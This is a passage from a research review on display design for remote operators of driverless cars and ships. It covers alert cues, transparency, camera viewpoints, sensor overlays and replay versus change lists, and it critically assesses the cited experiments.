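Some cues concern the vehicle's situation rather than an alarm's reliability. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) studied one such cue in simulated remote monitoring. Each of 24 participants watched fleets of three, five, seven and nine automated cars on a large screen in four 15-minute trials. For every car, they had forward video, a text message explaining any stop and a timer showing how long the car had been stationary. They had to decide which cars were stuck and hand those over to an imaginary second operator.

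The border of each video was green while the car was moving and normally turned amber once it had been stationary for ten seconds. In the last event for one car in each trial, Bogg and Birrell left the border unchanged during a much longer stop, though the timer kept running. Half of these stops were meant to prompt an intervention. They expected people to overlook more of the cars that needed help when the amber border was missing.

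The opposite happened. People intervened more often without the amber border, both when the car needed help and when it did not. Both differences were statistically significant (p = .004 and p = .002). The alert therefore prevented some needless interventions, but also some useful ones.

The instructions may explain why. Participants had learned that amber meant the car had stopped but predicted the stop would be temporary, so it worked more as reassurance than as a warning. Bogg and Birrell suggest that people feel pressure to act when a car sits still, and that this pressure eases when the car shows it is aware of its situation. Consistent with this, participants were more likely to intervene the longer a car stood still (a correlation of .83). More than half of needless interventions occurred while passengers were getting in or out, when the forward video did not show the cause of the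 delay. Some participants asked for an interior camera or progress messages for those stops.

The study is good evidence that a cue that uses almost no data can change what operators do. It is weaker evidence about whether a display should include the amber border. Participants had come to expect the border, so they may have taken its absence for a fault, which is different from working with a screen that never had one. Each participant also saw only four of the altered stops, always at the end of a car's run.

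The car's text messages were more closely linked to participants' decisions than the border was. When a message asked for help, participants intervened 92% of the time, and when it did not, they held back 94% of the time. This is useful as long as the messages are right. Bogg and Birrell recommend a confirming message when the car is performing as expected and no message when it is unsure. Sending no message is questionable, because silence could also mean that the connection has failed. A message such as "Stopped for four minutes, reason unknown" would prompt the operator to look without falsely reassuring them.

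### Showing the system's reasons and plans

Researchers call a display transparent if it shows what an automated system is doing, why, and what it will do next. For a driverless car at a line of cones, the display might show which cones the car has detected, which lane it has classified as closed, and the path it proposes.

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, found 17 controlled tests of such displays. Just over half came from military settings, and two concerned automated road vehicles. When people responded to a system's proposals or supervised it, transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding to mental workload, though results differed between tasks and displays. The reviewers compared the direction of the findings but did not calculate a combined effect. Pharmer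 and colleagues cite a later meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues that did, and that found a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed.

Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, were more sceptical. They reviewed tests of the most widely used transparency model, which arranges information into levels covering what the system is doing, its reasoning, and its predictions. Performance only sometimes improved as the model predicted. Effects on workload were mostly weak, and one experiment found no effect on situation awareness. Research teams had also put different information at the same level. Two experiments on "more transparency" may therefore have tested quite different screens, so an average of their results is hard to apply to any particular design.

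Van de Merwe and colleagues developed displays for an autonomous ship collision-avoidance system after observing and interviewing 11 professional navigators and holding workshops with five. *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) arranges the information in layers covering the system's perception, reasoning, decisions and planned actions. In the experiment that followed, published by the same group as *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance* (2024), 34 navigators interpreted what the system showed them. Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports effects on situation awareness and task performance but not on mental workload, and recommends giving supervisors this kind of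 information.

In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) also showed navigators layers of information from a collision-avoidance system. The navigators preferred the layers that helped them predict what would happen next. But adding layers did not improve all three levels of situation awareness, and the navigators tended to become passive in their decisions. The same could happen to remote operators who can approve a proposed path with one click.

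*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) describes a similar change as a benefit. With more transparency, people verified the automation's advice less and decided faster. This saves time when the advice is good. But Manzey and colleagues' participants made most of their correct decisions about unreliable alarms because they checked. A service that measures only speed could mistake a loss of checking for an improvement. The 2023 study also found that people verified more when the stakes were higher, and became better at rejecting wrong advice.

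In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants managing uncrewed vehicles agreed or disagreed with automated recommendations. A more transparent display made them faster and more accurate, and they felt less burdened. When their trust did not match the system's reliability, some of them also received a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully, but it did not affect accuracy. If this holds for remote operators, showing them the right evidence will improve their accuracy more than reminding them to be careful.

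*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three studies of licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear control-room simulator, the most realistic setting of any of these tests. Two supported showing crews the otherwise hidden effects of automation on individual plant components. Because of the third, Skraaning and Jamieson warned against assuming that the same approach works for "agent-oriented" automation, meaning software that carries out larger tasks with some independence. A robotaxi is more like such an agent than like an automatic valve, so the supportive results come from the less similar kind of automation.

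### How laboratory work differs from the job

Participants in these experiments encountered problems far more often than most remote operators probably do. In Manzey and colleagues' plant, an alarm sounded about every 11 to 19 seconds, depending on the group. Bogg and Birrell staged roughly one event that called for intervention per car every ten minutes, or almost one a minute with nine cars. Rarer problems would make the experiments too long. If one request in a thousand involved a real danger and each took 40 seconds to answer, a participant would need more than 220 hours to meet 20 dangers. But someone who finds a bad container every few minutes is constantly reminded why checking matters, while an operator who has answered a thousand harmless requests is not, so the high rate of checking in the laboratory may not last through months of work.

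Manzey and colleagues' participants also had unusual feedback. They practised with a buzzer that sounded after every mistake, then learned the alarm's exact error rates. Remote operators may never find out that an answer was wrong unless it causes a visible problem, and nobody can give them precise error rates for a street the software has not seen before.

Experience could change the results in either direction. Trained operators may recognise a false alarm at a glance, so checking would take them less effort than it took students. They may also learn that checks rarely change the answer and stop making them. The studies of professionals involved ship navigators and nuclear crews, and they do not show how a robotaxi operator would handle a string of short requests from cars in different streets.

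*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* identifies another gap in experiments on transparency, which have tended to ask for a single decision from a fixed set of evidence, while in many real situations the evidence builds up over time. At the cones, an operator who waits five seconds may see the worker step back onto the pavement or wave the car through. A participant in a typical transparency experiment would learn nothing by waiting, so the results cannot show whether a remote operator should answer now or keep watching.

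## Experiments on camera views, 3D models and sensor overlays

An operator who opens a live feed from a stopped car has to work out where the car is, what is around it and what it needs help with. This takes time even when the picture is good, and a company could plan its staffing if it knew how long. One estimate, from research on people sitting in automated cars, is about seven seconds.

### The seven-second figure

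Some automated cars expect the person in the driver's seat to take over when the software reaches its limits. In an emergency, drivers can grab the wheel or hit the brakes in about a second, but they may not yet understand the traffic around them. In 2017, Lu, Coster and de Winter showed people traffic clips lasting one to 20 seconds. After each clip, participants recreated the scene in a top-down view by placing cars around their own. They needed about seven seconds of viewing to know how many cars there were and where, and up to 20 seconds to know how fast the cars were going relative to one another.

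Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020), in *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making*, used the same method with 32 participants from a master's-level course but added a hazard. In some clips a car ahead braked to a standstill, and participants had to choose between swerving left, swerving right, only braking and doing nothing. They remembered the surrounding cars about as well with the hazard as without it, except in the one-second clips. There the hazard made their memory worse, presumably because it kept them from looking in the mirror.

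The doctoral thesis *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* (Mutzenich, 2022) argues that remote operators are likely to need longer to understand a scene, because they often join with no prior awareness of it, see it through a degraded picture and lack the feeling of being there. This is plausible, but the participants behind the seven-second figure had some of the same disadvantages. They watched clips in a laboratory, and each clip showed a scene they had not seen before.

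The bigger difference is in the task. In the 2020 clips, the participant's car was always in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway, with five or six other cars around it that never changed lanes. The animation was sharp and included all three mirrors. The scene had no pedestrians or roadworks, and nothing in it was hard to interpret. Participants who remembered the cars' positions well were only somewhat more likely to choose the right manoeuvre.

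Seven seconds is therefore a poor estimate of how long an operator needs to understand why a car has stopped at some cones. The operator may need only two seconds if the cones are in plain view, or half a minute if a van hides some of them, and knowing how many cars are behind helps little in either case. Participants in the simulator study by Schrank and colleagues took 29 to 54 seconds, but those times also include entering an answer, so they don't show how long understanding the scene takes.

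How operators get camera views also affects how long they take to get the vehicle moving again. Mutzenich describes early field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles in which operators responded to a problem by first looking around with the cameras. The cameras panned automatically, which added a fixed 18 seconds before the operator could drive on.

### Looking around with a headset or a mouse

Mutzenich tested 52 drivers to see how the display affects their decisions. They watched 60 short films recorded by a 360-degree camera on the roof of a stationary car. The films showed typical situations that might make a driverless car ask for help, such as cones across a side road, temporary traffic lights, a closed gate or an object in the lane. For each film, the drivers pressed a key to send the car straight on, left, right or into reverse.

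Participants watched half of the films in a virtual-reality headset, turning their heads to look around, and the other half on a 27-inch monitor, dragging the picture with a mouse. With the headset, they took 20% less time to decide and were more than twice as likely to be right. If "twice as likely" refers to odds, as it often does in this kind of analysis, the improvement may be smaller than it sounds. For example, going from 80% correct to 89% doubles the odds.

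The experiment may mainly have measured the effect of having to fetch each view, so the result doesn't necessarily favor headsets. The headset showed about 90 degrees of the scene at once, against about 60 on the monitor, and turning your head is quicker than dragging a picture. A desk with several screens side by side would also show most directions without any dragging. Having to fetch views is a concern for any display that requires a click to show extra cameras.

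The films were also clearer than many real requests would be. Mutzenich and her colleagues made 90 and rejected 22 because the correct decision was open to dispute. Rejecting them made it possible to score the answers, but it also removed the kind of scene in which a car is likely to need a person's help.

Other research that Mutzenich reviews is less favourable to headsets. In a 2018 study by Georg and colleagues, people who drove a real test vehicle remotely were more satisfied with a headset but still had several collisions in narrow city streets. In 2020, Georg and colleagues found no significant difference in situation awareness between a headset and ordinary monitors. With higher-quality video, participants decided more accurately whether the car could continue, so a company with limited bandwidth might do better to improve the quality of its existing video feeds than to add more. Headsets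 can also cause nausea and headaches, and Mutzenich recommends them only for short periods of supervision.

### A rear view that made people worse

In the thesis, Mutzenich also directly tested whether more information helps. She analysed results from 94 British drivers, who each watched 16 driving clips at home. Some clips had a rear view in the top left corner, some had road sound, some had both and some had neither. After each clip, participants typed answers to three questions about what they had seen, what it meant and what might happen next. One question was why they needed to leave extra space while overtaking a van.

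Participants got about half the answers right, and they did slightly worse when the rear view was on the screen. Sound made no measurable difference. Mutzenich then counted only the correct answers participants felt confident about, to exclude lucky guesses. Scores fell by more than 25%, and were still lower with the rear view.

She had expected the opposite, as had Mutzenich and colleagues in their earlier study with ten drivers, who thought a rear view would make the scene more immersive. But the rear view could not help in this experiment, because everybody had to be able to answer the same questions, so none concerned anything behind the car. The inset also covered a corner of the road ahead. The experiment shows that an irrelevant view can be a hindrance, but it did not test how much a rear view would help an operator whose car is about to reverse.

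The sound was at a similar disadvantage, because none of the questions depended on it. The microphone was on the bonnet, where it picked up a lot of wind. People scored higher with the sound on in the one clip with a car horn, but one clip is weak evidence. It is still unknown whether hearing a siren or a shouted instruction would help a remote operator.

Mutzenich also used the answers to check whether perception, comprehension and prediction are separate skills. If they were, people who did well on one prediction question should tend to do well on the others. Instead, the questions grouped by subject into four clusters, covering the space around the car, developing hazards, driving manoeuvres and other road users. This finding is tentative because the study had only 94 people for 48 questions, and the clusters accounted for only 36% of the variation. If it holds, a display that improves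 an operator's sense of space may not improve their sense of danger, and this would not show up in a test that covers only where the cars are.

### What each viewpoint hides

Most remote operators' screens show the street roughly as a driver would see it. *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance, situation awareness* (Schrank, Kaas and colleagues, 2026) compares this view with two others: a third-person view, in which the camera appears to be above and behind the vehicle, as in many driving games, and a bird's-eye view, which looks straight down.

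The driver's view is familiar, and people recognise objects in it quickly. Its weaknesses are that near objects hide far ones and that distances shrink towards the horizon. A point on flat ground at distance *d* appears below the horizon by an angle that depends on the camera's height *h*:

angle = arctan(*h* / *d*)

From a camera 3.2 metres up, about right for a shuttle bus, a car 40 metres away appears 4.6 degrees below the horizon and one 50 metres away 3.7 degrees below it. The ten metres between them, which may decide whether there is room to turn, take up less than one degree of the picture. Raising the camera to 7 metres increases that to about two degrees. A view from straight above removes the problem, since ten metres on the ground is then the same length everywhere in the picture.

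A bird's-eye view does not show height, and people and objects look unfamiliar from above, so the operator may see exactly where something is without knowing what it is. The third-person view is a compromise that shows the vehicle and more of its surroundings but still distorts distances. The designer's choice of camera position determines what this view hides.

These distortions add to the general difficulty of working from video. In their earlier study of an operator's desk, Schrank and colleagues cite research from 2001 in which remote observers using video did poorly at orienting themselves and identifying objects.

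Robotaxis don't have a camera 30 metres overhead, so a real service would need roadside cameras, where they exist, or software to produce the view. The software could reshape the car's own camera pictures, which introduces inaccuracies, or display a 3D perception model from above. That model would show any objects the perception software had wrongly detected and leave out any it had missed. An experiment with a perfect overhead camera therefore shows the most that such a view could offer.

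*Bird's Eye View Effect on Situational Awareness in Remote Driving* (Boker and Lanir, 2023) tested a bird's-eye view in simulated remote driving. Schrank and colleagues cite the study when they say that the view helps people judge distances but that people have difficulty recognising objects from above, and when they recommend using the view cautiously. All the scenes in Boker and Lanir's study seem to have taken place in bright daylight under blue skies, which prompted Schrank and colleagues to add fog.

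### Turning left in the fog

In a 2026 experiment by Schrank and colleagues, mainly at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), 37 people played the remote operator of a driverless shuttle. The shuttle had stopped at a city junction because the traffic signal had failed, and it needed to turn left across two lanes of oncoming traffic. Participants watched the cars, cyclists and pedestrians, waited for a gap and pressed a button to start the turn.

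Each participant did this with all three views, in clear air and in fog that cut visibility to 25 metres. In half the trials, software drew 3D boxes around the road users that mattered for the turn. Everyone did each of the 12 combinations twice.

The boxes made a large difference in fog and almost none in clear air. The paper gives the averages for fog, and those for clear air can be calculated from its overall averages.

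| Average result | Clear, no boxes | Clear, boxes | Fog, no boxes | Fog, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Distance to nearest oncoming vehicle | 27 m | 27 m | 19 m | 26 m |
| Self-rated situation awareness (−14 to +46) | 24.7 | 26.5 | 10.6 | 23.9 |
| Mental workload (1 to 21) | 10.7 | 10.3 | 17.6 | 12.5 |

Some individual collision rates were above 1, so the numbers are probably closer to collisions per turn than to the share of turns that ended in a collision. They are high either way, with roughly one collision for every nine turns even in clear air. Schrank and colleagues suspect that some participants turned recklessly because mistakes had no consequences for them. The shuttle also seems to have turned whenever a participant pressed the button, while a working ADS should refuse to drive into an oncoming car. The experiment is useful for comparing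 displays, but its collision rates are a poor guide to how often a real service would crash.

The awareness scores should also be read with some caution, because they come from a questionnaire in which participants rated their own understanding and how much the situation demanded of them. A display that made people feel better informed without informing them would also raise these scores. The collision and distance results are consistent with the scores, which makes the improvement in fog more believable.

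### The best view depends on what is visible

Averaged over all conditions, the choice of view had no significant effect on collisions, awareness or workload. In fog without boxes, however, the collision rate was 0.36 with the driver's view, 0.23 with the view labelled bird's-eye in the results and 0.65 with the one labelled third-person. Adding the boxes lowered all three rates to 0.12.

The paper is unclear about which of the two raised views did so badly. The results report poor performance with the third-person view, but the recommendations link worse performance to the bird's-eye view. The list of camera settings puts the "third-person" camera 30 metres up and pointing straight down, which is a bird's-eye position, so the labels may have been swapped. The overhead camera seems more likely to have done badly, since from 30 metres up, in fog with 25 metres of visibility, it would have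 shown very little of the road.

Schrank and colleagues conclude that the best view depends on the scenario, and that perspective matters little as long as the operator can see the relevant objects. This is a sensible reading of their results, but it rests on one kind of decision, choosing a gap in traffic, which depends on distance and speed. To recognise that a man in a yellow jacket is waving the car through, an operator needs to see the man's hands, and an overhead view would be a bad choice for that.

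The researchers also tested each view separately. An operator with the driver's view on one screen and an overhead view on another might benefit from both, or might lose time switching between them.

### The extra five seconds

Participants took longer to decide with the boxes, averaging 28.3 seconds compared with 23.5 without them. Schrank and colleagues suggest that people may have been more careful because they could see more of the road users they had to give way to, or that the boxes may have given them more to process. They propose using eye tracking to find out.

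Participants probably spent some of the extra time waiting for traffic. Between five and twelve vehicles in each lane separated one gap from the next, so a participant who skipped a doubtful gap had to wait for more vehicles to pass. A few cautious decisions like this could raise the average by several seconds even if nobody was thinking more slowly.

For a company, the delay matters more than its cause. If every request took a fifth longer, an operator who was busy 80% of the time would be busy 96% of the time, and cars would start to queue. Showing the boxes only when the picture is poor would help, since that is when they prevented collisions. But operators would then have less practice with the boxes and would be using them in the hardest conditions.

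Schrank and colleagues also report that people who decided faster had more collisions, and they advise against setting time limits for remote operators. A limit would push people towards the first gap that looked acceptable.

### Laser points, boxes and warning signs

DLR researchers had tested two overlays before this. *Assisting the remote assistant*, a 2024 online study by Schrank, Wendorff and Oehl, used real driving footage and data from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Software coloured the laser points by type of object, for example one colour for vehicles and another for pedestrians. When visibility was low, showing the coloured points over the video raised participants' situation awareness on an objective measure. This supports the 2026 result, which relied on self-ratings.

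Schrank, Wilbrink and colleagues introduced the left-turn task in *Improving road user perception in adverse weather* (2025). To keep the screen uncluttered, their software drew boxes around only the road users relevant to the turn. With the boxes, participants had fewer collisions, better situation awareness and a better opinion of the display. The benefit was clearest in fog and at a moderate workload. The 2026 experiment largely replicated these findings, which makes them more reliable than most in this field, though both experiments came from the same group and used the same task.

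All these overlays seem to work by adding information that the camera picture lacks. In fog, the picture barely shows a car 40 metres away, so a box around the car gives the operator new information, whereas the same box adds little in clear air because the operator can already see the car. Boxes also make objects stand out, which Schrank and colleagues think helped with unfamiliar views as well as with fog.

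Srinivasan, Tribulowski and Lindner (2024), in *Evaluation of Different HMIs to Improve Operator Hazard Perception and User Experience*, tested boxes drawn around possible hazards in real video from a town. Their 37 participants sat at a remote-driving desk with three large monitors, a steering wheel and pedals. They watched 15 clips of about 30 seconds each and could brake when they saw danger. Some clips had no overlay, some had boxes, and some had boxes with a warning sign.

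Boxes made the task feel easier, lowering its average difficulty rating from 2.74 to 2.18 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult). Adding the warning sign barely changed the rating (2.17). People also identified slightly more hazards with an overlay, but the gain was significant for only one of the three kinds of hazard, in which a harmless object was a sign of possible danger, such as a child's scooter lying between parked cars.

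The scooter clips also show that a box can direct the operator's attention to an object without making clear why it matters. Seven participants did not see an unattended pushchair or parked bikes as a hazard, although a child might have been close by, and six found the boxes on such objects misleading. A label such as "child may be nearby" might have helped more than a general warning sign, though Srinivasan and colleagues did not test one.

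### When the box is wrong

Neither Srinivasan and colleagues nor Schrank and colleagues in 2026 report a condition in which a box was missing, misplaced or drawn where there was no object. The 2024 study used real lidar data, so its software may have coloured some objects wrongly, but the published summary of the results does not report those cases separately. The good results for overlays therefore come mostly from overlays that were correct, or at least not deliberately made wrong.

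This is a serious gap because an overlay is hardest to check in the conditions where it helps most. On a clear day, an operator can see that a box surrounds an empty patch of road or that a cyclist has no box, but in thick fog the picture may show nothing to compare the boxes with. Weather can also degrade the sensors that produce the boxes, whereas the boxes in the simulator apparently stayed reliable however thick the fog was.

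A missing box is the more dangerous error in a left turn. Suppose the software fails to box one oncoming vehicle in fifty. While an operator watches ten vehicles go by, the chance that at least one of them has no box is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

Most of those vehicles would pass harmlessly, but each would make a gap look longer than it was. An operator with no boxes knows that the fog is hiding something and may keep the car where it is, but one who has come to rely on them may assume the road is clear wherever no boxes appear.

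Selective boxes introduce another kind of error, because software that highlights only the relevant road users makes part of the judgement that the operator is there to make. If it doesn't highlight a man on the pavement and he then steps off the kerb, the operator may be watching the highlighted road users and miss him.

A display could reduce these risks by showing where the sensors have a clear view, so that an empty area the lidar has scanned would look different from one it could not reach. It could also draw the raw laser points along with the boxes. A cluster of points without a box might be an object the software had missed, and a box with no points inside might be a phantom. Both additions would clutter the display, and researchers would need to test them with deliberate errors.

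### Liking a display and performing well with it

Whether a drawn 3D scene, such as the 3D perception model, is better than a flat map may depend on the task. In 2001, St. John, Cowen and colleagues found that 3D views helped people understand the shape of things, while flat 2D views were better for judging relative positions. Positions are easier to judge on a map partly because a map drawn from above shows distance directly. In a flat picture of a 3D scene, an object could be small and close or larger and further away, so the viewer has to infer its distance.

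A remote operator might therefore need two displays of the same 3D model. A view from the driver's position would make it easier to tell a parked lorry from a site cabin, while a plan view with a scale would be better for deciding whether a two-metre-wide car can get past the obstacle.

Operators may not choose the right display if left to decide for themselves. In 2005, Smallman and St. John described "naive realism", people's misplaced faith in realistic displays. Seeing feels effortless and complete, so people expect a lifelike picture to give them accurate information, and they prefer it even for tasks where a plainer display would work better.

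The newer experiments show signs of the same mismatch between preference and performance. In clear air, participants in the 2026 DLR study rated the view labelled third-person as more usable than the bird's-eye view, by 19.1 points to 17.1 on a scale with a maximum of 28. But over the whole experiment, they took about three seconds longer to decide with the third-person view. Srinivasan and colleagues' participants found boxes helpful when people appeared suddenly, but did not identify significantly more of those hazards with them. A company that chose displays based on operators' preferences could easily pick the wrong ones, although operators may also stop using a display they dislike.

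### Comparisons that researchers have not run

All of these experiments gave every participant some video or an animation. They compared different views, or the same view with and without something added. No published experiment seems to have given some operators only an alert from a vehicle and others full sensor context, with both groups answering the same requests. The closest match is still the chemical-plant work by Manzey and colleagues, where the extra evidence was a single image that was always correct.

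One reason may be that the comparison looks pointless, since nobody can choose a gap in traffic from a message that says "Car 212 needs attention". But an operator with only that alert can still leave the car where it is or send someone to it. A fair test would allow those answers and count how often operators with and without context sent a car into danger, sent a technician out for nothing or left a car blocking the road. Context might mainly reduce wasted journeys, with little change in safety. The results would help a company decide whether to pay for eight video feeds per car.

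The test should also include a group that gets an alert, a reason and one still image, since the smallest useful package may lie between the extremes. Another group should see only the 3D perception model, and the software should occasionally make mistakes.

Such an experiment would need about 430 independent answers for each display to detect a fall in wrong answers from 10% to 5% with the usual standards of statistical confidence. Thirty-seven people answering 24 requests each would produce 888 answers, but these would be divided among all the displays, and answers from the same person are not independent.

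This research also lacks trained operators. Schrank and colleagues say that hardly any were available to take part, and their participants were mostly young drivers who liked technology. Professionals might learn to read an overhead view that confuses a beginner, and might equally learn to trust boxes that have been right for months. Each DLR participant saw each combination of view, weather and boxes only twice, which is too little practice to show either effect.

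## Experiments on replay and other ways to show what happened earlier

Camera views, 3D models and overlays mostly show the street as it is now, but a car may have asked for help because of something that happened a few seconds earlier. At the cones, a live picture shows one cone standing in the left lane but not the lorry that knocked it there. It also doesn't show what made the car stop, or that the man in the yellow jacket has just walked behind the works truck and may step out again.

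Remote operators connect to a car only after confirming its notification, according to experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), so they miss what happened earlier. The system can show them a replay, as Waymo does with its rewind function, or a written list of the events.

### Why people miss changes

Change blindness is the failure to notice a visual change, often after looking away. In a typical experiment, people see two pictures of a scene that differ in one prominent element. If a blank screen appears briefly between the pictures, they need significant time and effort to find the difference, because the blank hides the sudden movement that would normally draw their eyes. St. John and Smallman (2006), in *Getting Back Up to Speed*, add that people store only the details they need at the time, so they have little to compare the new picture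 with. People also overestimate how well they notice changes, so an operator who looks back at a street may wrongly feel sure that nothing has moved.

This can happen when a remote operator returns to a car after dealing with another, or switches between camera views. An operator connecting to a car for the first time has even less information, because they have no earlier picture to remember.

### Instant replay against a list of changes

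*Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005) compared replay with a written list in a naval simulation. The 35 participants watched a map of about 50 aircraft and reported changes that might signal a threat, such as an aircraft turning towards their ship. Each person did three 15-minute sessions, each with about 36 of these changes. Five times per session, the screen went blank for 30 seconds or two minutes while the aircraft kept moving.

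One group had only the map and a panel with data on the aircraft they selected. A second group also had a replay button, which played back everything since the start of the last interruption at 20 times normal speed. A third had the same replay with red triangles and a "pop" sound marking each change, and a fourth had the triangles and sounds without the replay. The last group had a table that gave the time of each change, the aircraft and a short description. Clicking a line highlighted the aircraft on the map.

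| What participants had | Average time to report a change that happened in view | Average time to report a change that happened during an interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Map only | 17 s | 23 s |
| Map and basic replay | 22 s | 32 s |
| Map and list | 1 s | 10 s |

These times leave out the interruption itself. People with the list missed no changes and made the fewest errors. Those with the basic replay reported only half of the changes that happened during interruptions, and overall they missed about as many as people with no aid. People with the triangles but no replay missed few changes but made the most errors, because they could see which aircraft had changed but had to guess how.

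A replay helps only if the viewer notices the change while watching it. At 20 times normal speed, two minutes pass in six seconds, with dozens of symbols moving at once. The map also didn't show altitude, so a replay couldn't reveal that an aircraft had descended. Watching a replay also takes attention away from the live map, so it effectively lengthens the interruption, as St. John and Smallman point out.

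Participants kept using the basic replay anyway, about 32 times per session, although each session had only five interruptions. This is why St. John and colleagues call its usefulness "beguiling". A replay looks familiar and realistic, and it lets people watch a change happen instead of inferring it. The researchers link its appeal to the naive realism that draws people to lifelike 3D displays.

The experiment had only seven people per group, and the researchers were developing the list themselves. The list also seems to have been complete and correct, which a list from a car's software would not always be. Replaying slow-moving symbols at 20 times normal speed is very different from showing a few seconds of street video, in which a lorry hitting a cone is easy to see. The results are good evidence against fast replays of busy maps, but little evidence for or against short video clips.

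### When the list did not help

In *Supporting dynamic change detection*, 51 students used a similar simulation but had more to do. They classified aircraft, judged how soon hostile ones would arrive and fired missiles at them, while watching for aircraft that turned hostile. The 25 students with a list of changes missed 14.9% of the critical changes, compared with 13.2% for those without it, a difference that was not significant. But the students with the list found the work more mentally demanding, and hostile aircraft hit their ship significantly more often.

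Eye tracking showed that the students who had the list directed only about 4% of their fixations at it. They were also more likely than the other students to look at a changed aircraft without noticing the change. The extra display may have taken attention they needed to make sense of what they saw.

This list was worse than the 2005 version in some ways. It made no sound, and it logged all 33 changes in each four-minute scenario, although only eight were critical. Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues (2012), in *Supporting change detection in complex dynamic situations*, found that even a list with a lower information load was ineffective in the same kind of task. A list did help when noticing changes was the students' only job.

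A remote operator handling one request at a time is probably closer to that simpler situation, because finding out what happened is the main task. An operator who also has to monitor other vehicles is more like the busy students. Those students neglected the list, much as people with extra work checked fewer alarms in Manzey and colleagues' chemical plant study.

### A timeline for drone operators

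Scott, Mercier and colleagues (2006), in *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, thought replay had done badly in the 2005 experiment partly because of its design. They said the tool did not highlight events or let people choose which to watch, although the version with red triangles did highlight them. Their own tool had a timeline with an icon for each event. In one version, clicking an icon showed the map as it was at that moment. Another version could also play any stretch of time at about ten times normal speed.

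Nine students supervised four simulated drones for 35 minutes, some with one of these tools and some without. Six times, they went to another room to do a different task for about two minutes. When they came back, they had to respond to whatever had changed.

Some of the decisions depended on what had happened earlier. In one, a threat area had appeared on a drone's route, and the drone could go round it on either side. The northern route was better because the area had been moving south during the interruption, but a student who looked only at the area's current position could not know that. A remote operator has a similar problem when a pedestrian disappears behind a truck, since the direction the pedestrian was walking suggests where they will come out.

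Students with a timeline detected 90% of the events, compared with 75% for those without. They tended to recover faster when the decision was complex, especially with the version that only jumped between events. They tended to be slower when the decision was simple, apparently because they looked through icons they did not need. With nine people, these results are only suggestive, and the tools had no significant effect on recovery time (p = .632). Scott and colleagues call the timeline's effect on the accuracy of simple decisions significant, but its p-value of .102 is just above even their lenient threshold of .1.

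Besides the current map, the students without a timeline had a message log with critical events in red, so the comparison was between a written list and the same list with a timeline added. This is a weak test of replay, but it suggests how to design a history display. Several participants found the timeline cluttered. They based their decisions on the icons for threats and targets, and used those for drone status only to fill in a report afterwards. Scott and colleagues recommend including only events that bear on the operator's goals. For a car at roadworks, that would include a moved cone but not every vehicle that drove past.

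Later work was more encouraging. A 2014 study by Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings, summarised in the University of Waterloo's *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations*, simulated a team of drone operators and their commander. Participants were faster and more accurate when they had help recovering from interruptions.

A search found no newer experiments on replay in remote vehicle assistance. The argument for giving robotaxi operators a replay function is therefore based on military simulations and reasoning.

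### A catch-up screen for ships

Another way to help an operator who arrives late is the "quickly getting into the loop" display that Thomas Porathe, a design researcher in Norway, proposes in *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* (2021). The display would open by itself when a ship raises an alarm. It would summarise the situation, show how the ship's software interprets it and what the software plans to do, and let the operator overrule the plan.

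Porathe (2022), in *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships*, sketches a display for the remote operator of an autonomous ship. An icon shows the type of problem, and the colour of the border shows how serious it is. Other symbols show the visibility, wind and current. A short text explains the problem beside a map or camera view, and a countdown shows how long the operator has before the ship acts. In his example, another vessel is approaching from the left and should give way but has not, and the ship will turn in 36 seconds unless the operator chooses another action.

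The display shows the software's conclusion about what has happened instead of a replay. This is quicker to read but only as good as the software's diagnosis. Porathe acknowledges that a wrong diagnosis would fill the screen with irrelevant information and waste time, and that the display would not open at all if the software failed to notice a problem. An operator with a replay could at least look for signs that the diagnosis was wrong.

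Porathe developed the first version at his desk during the pandemic, without interviewing operators, and in 2022 he left testing to future studies. *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (Porathe, 2023) also reports no test and leaves open whether operators need six seconds or six minutes to take over. A search found no later test.

An earlier European project, in which Porathe took part, planned for each operator to look after six ships and spend ten minutes of every hour on each one, so that when an alarm came, the operator would already know the ship and have less catching up to do. This would not work for robotaxis. With about 43 cars per operator, each car would get less than a minute and a half per hour, and the operator would have no time left to answer requests.

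### Ten seconds at the cones

Suppose that in the ten seconds before the operator connects, a lorry knocks a cone into the left lane. The man in the yellow jacket waves the car forward and then walks behind the works truck. The car stops because it cannot tell which lane is closed. The lorry hitting the cone and the man's wave each take about a second. The car's software, which does not recognise gestures in this example, produces this list:

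- 9 s ago: lorry knocked cone into left lane
- 5 s ago: person walked behind works truck
- 3 s ago: stopped, lane closure unclear

The list has 24 words, which takes about six seconds to read at four words per second.

| | Replay at normal speed | Replay at double speed | Three-line list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 10 s | 5 s | About 6 s |
| Lorry hits the cone | On screen for 1 s | On screen for 0.5 s | Stated |
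| Man waves the car forward | On screen for 1 s | On screen for 0.5 s | Missing |
| Man walks behind the truck | Shown | Shown, but easier to miss | Stated |
| Why the car stopped | Not shown | Not shown | Stated |

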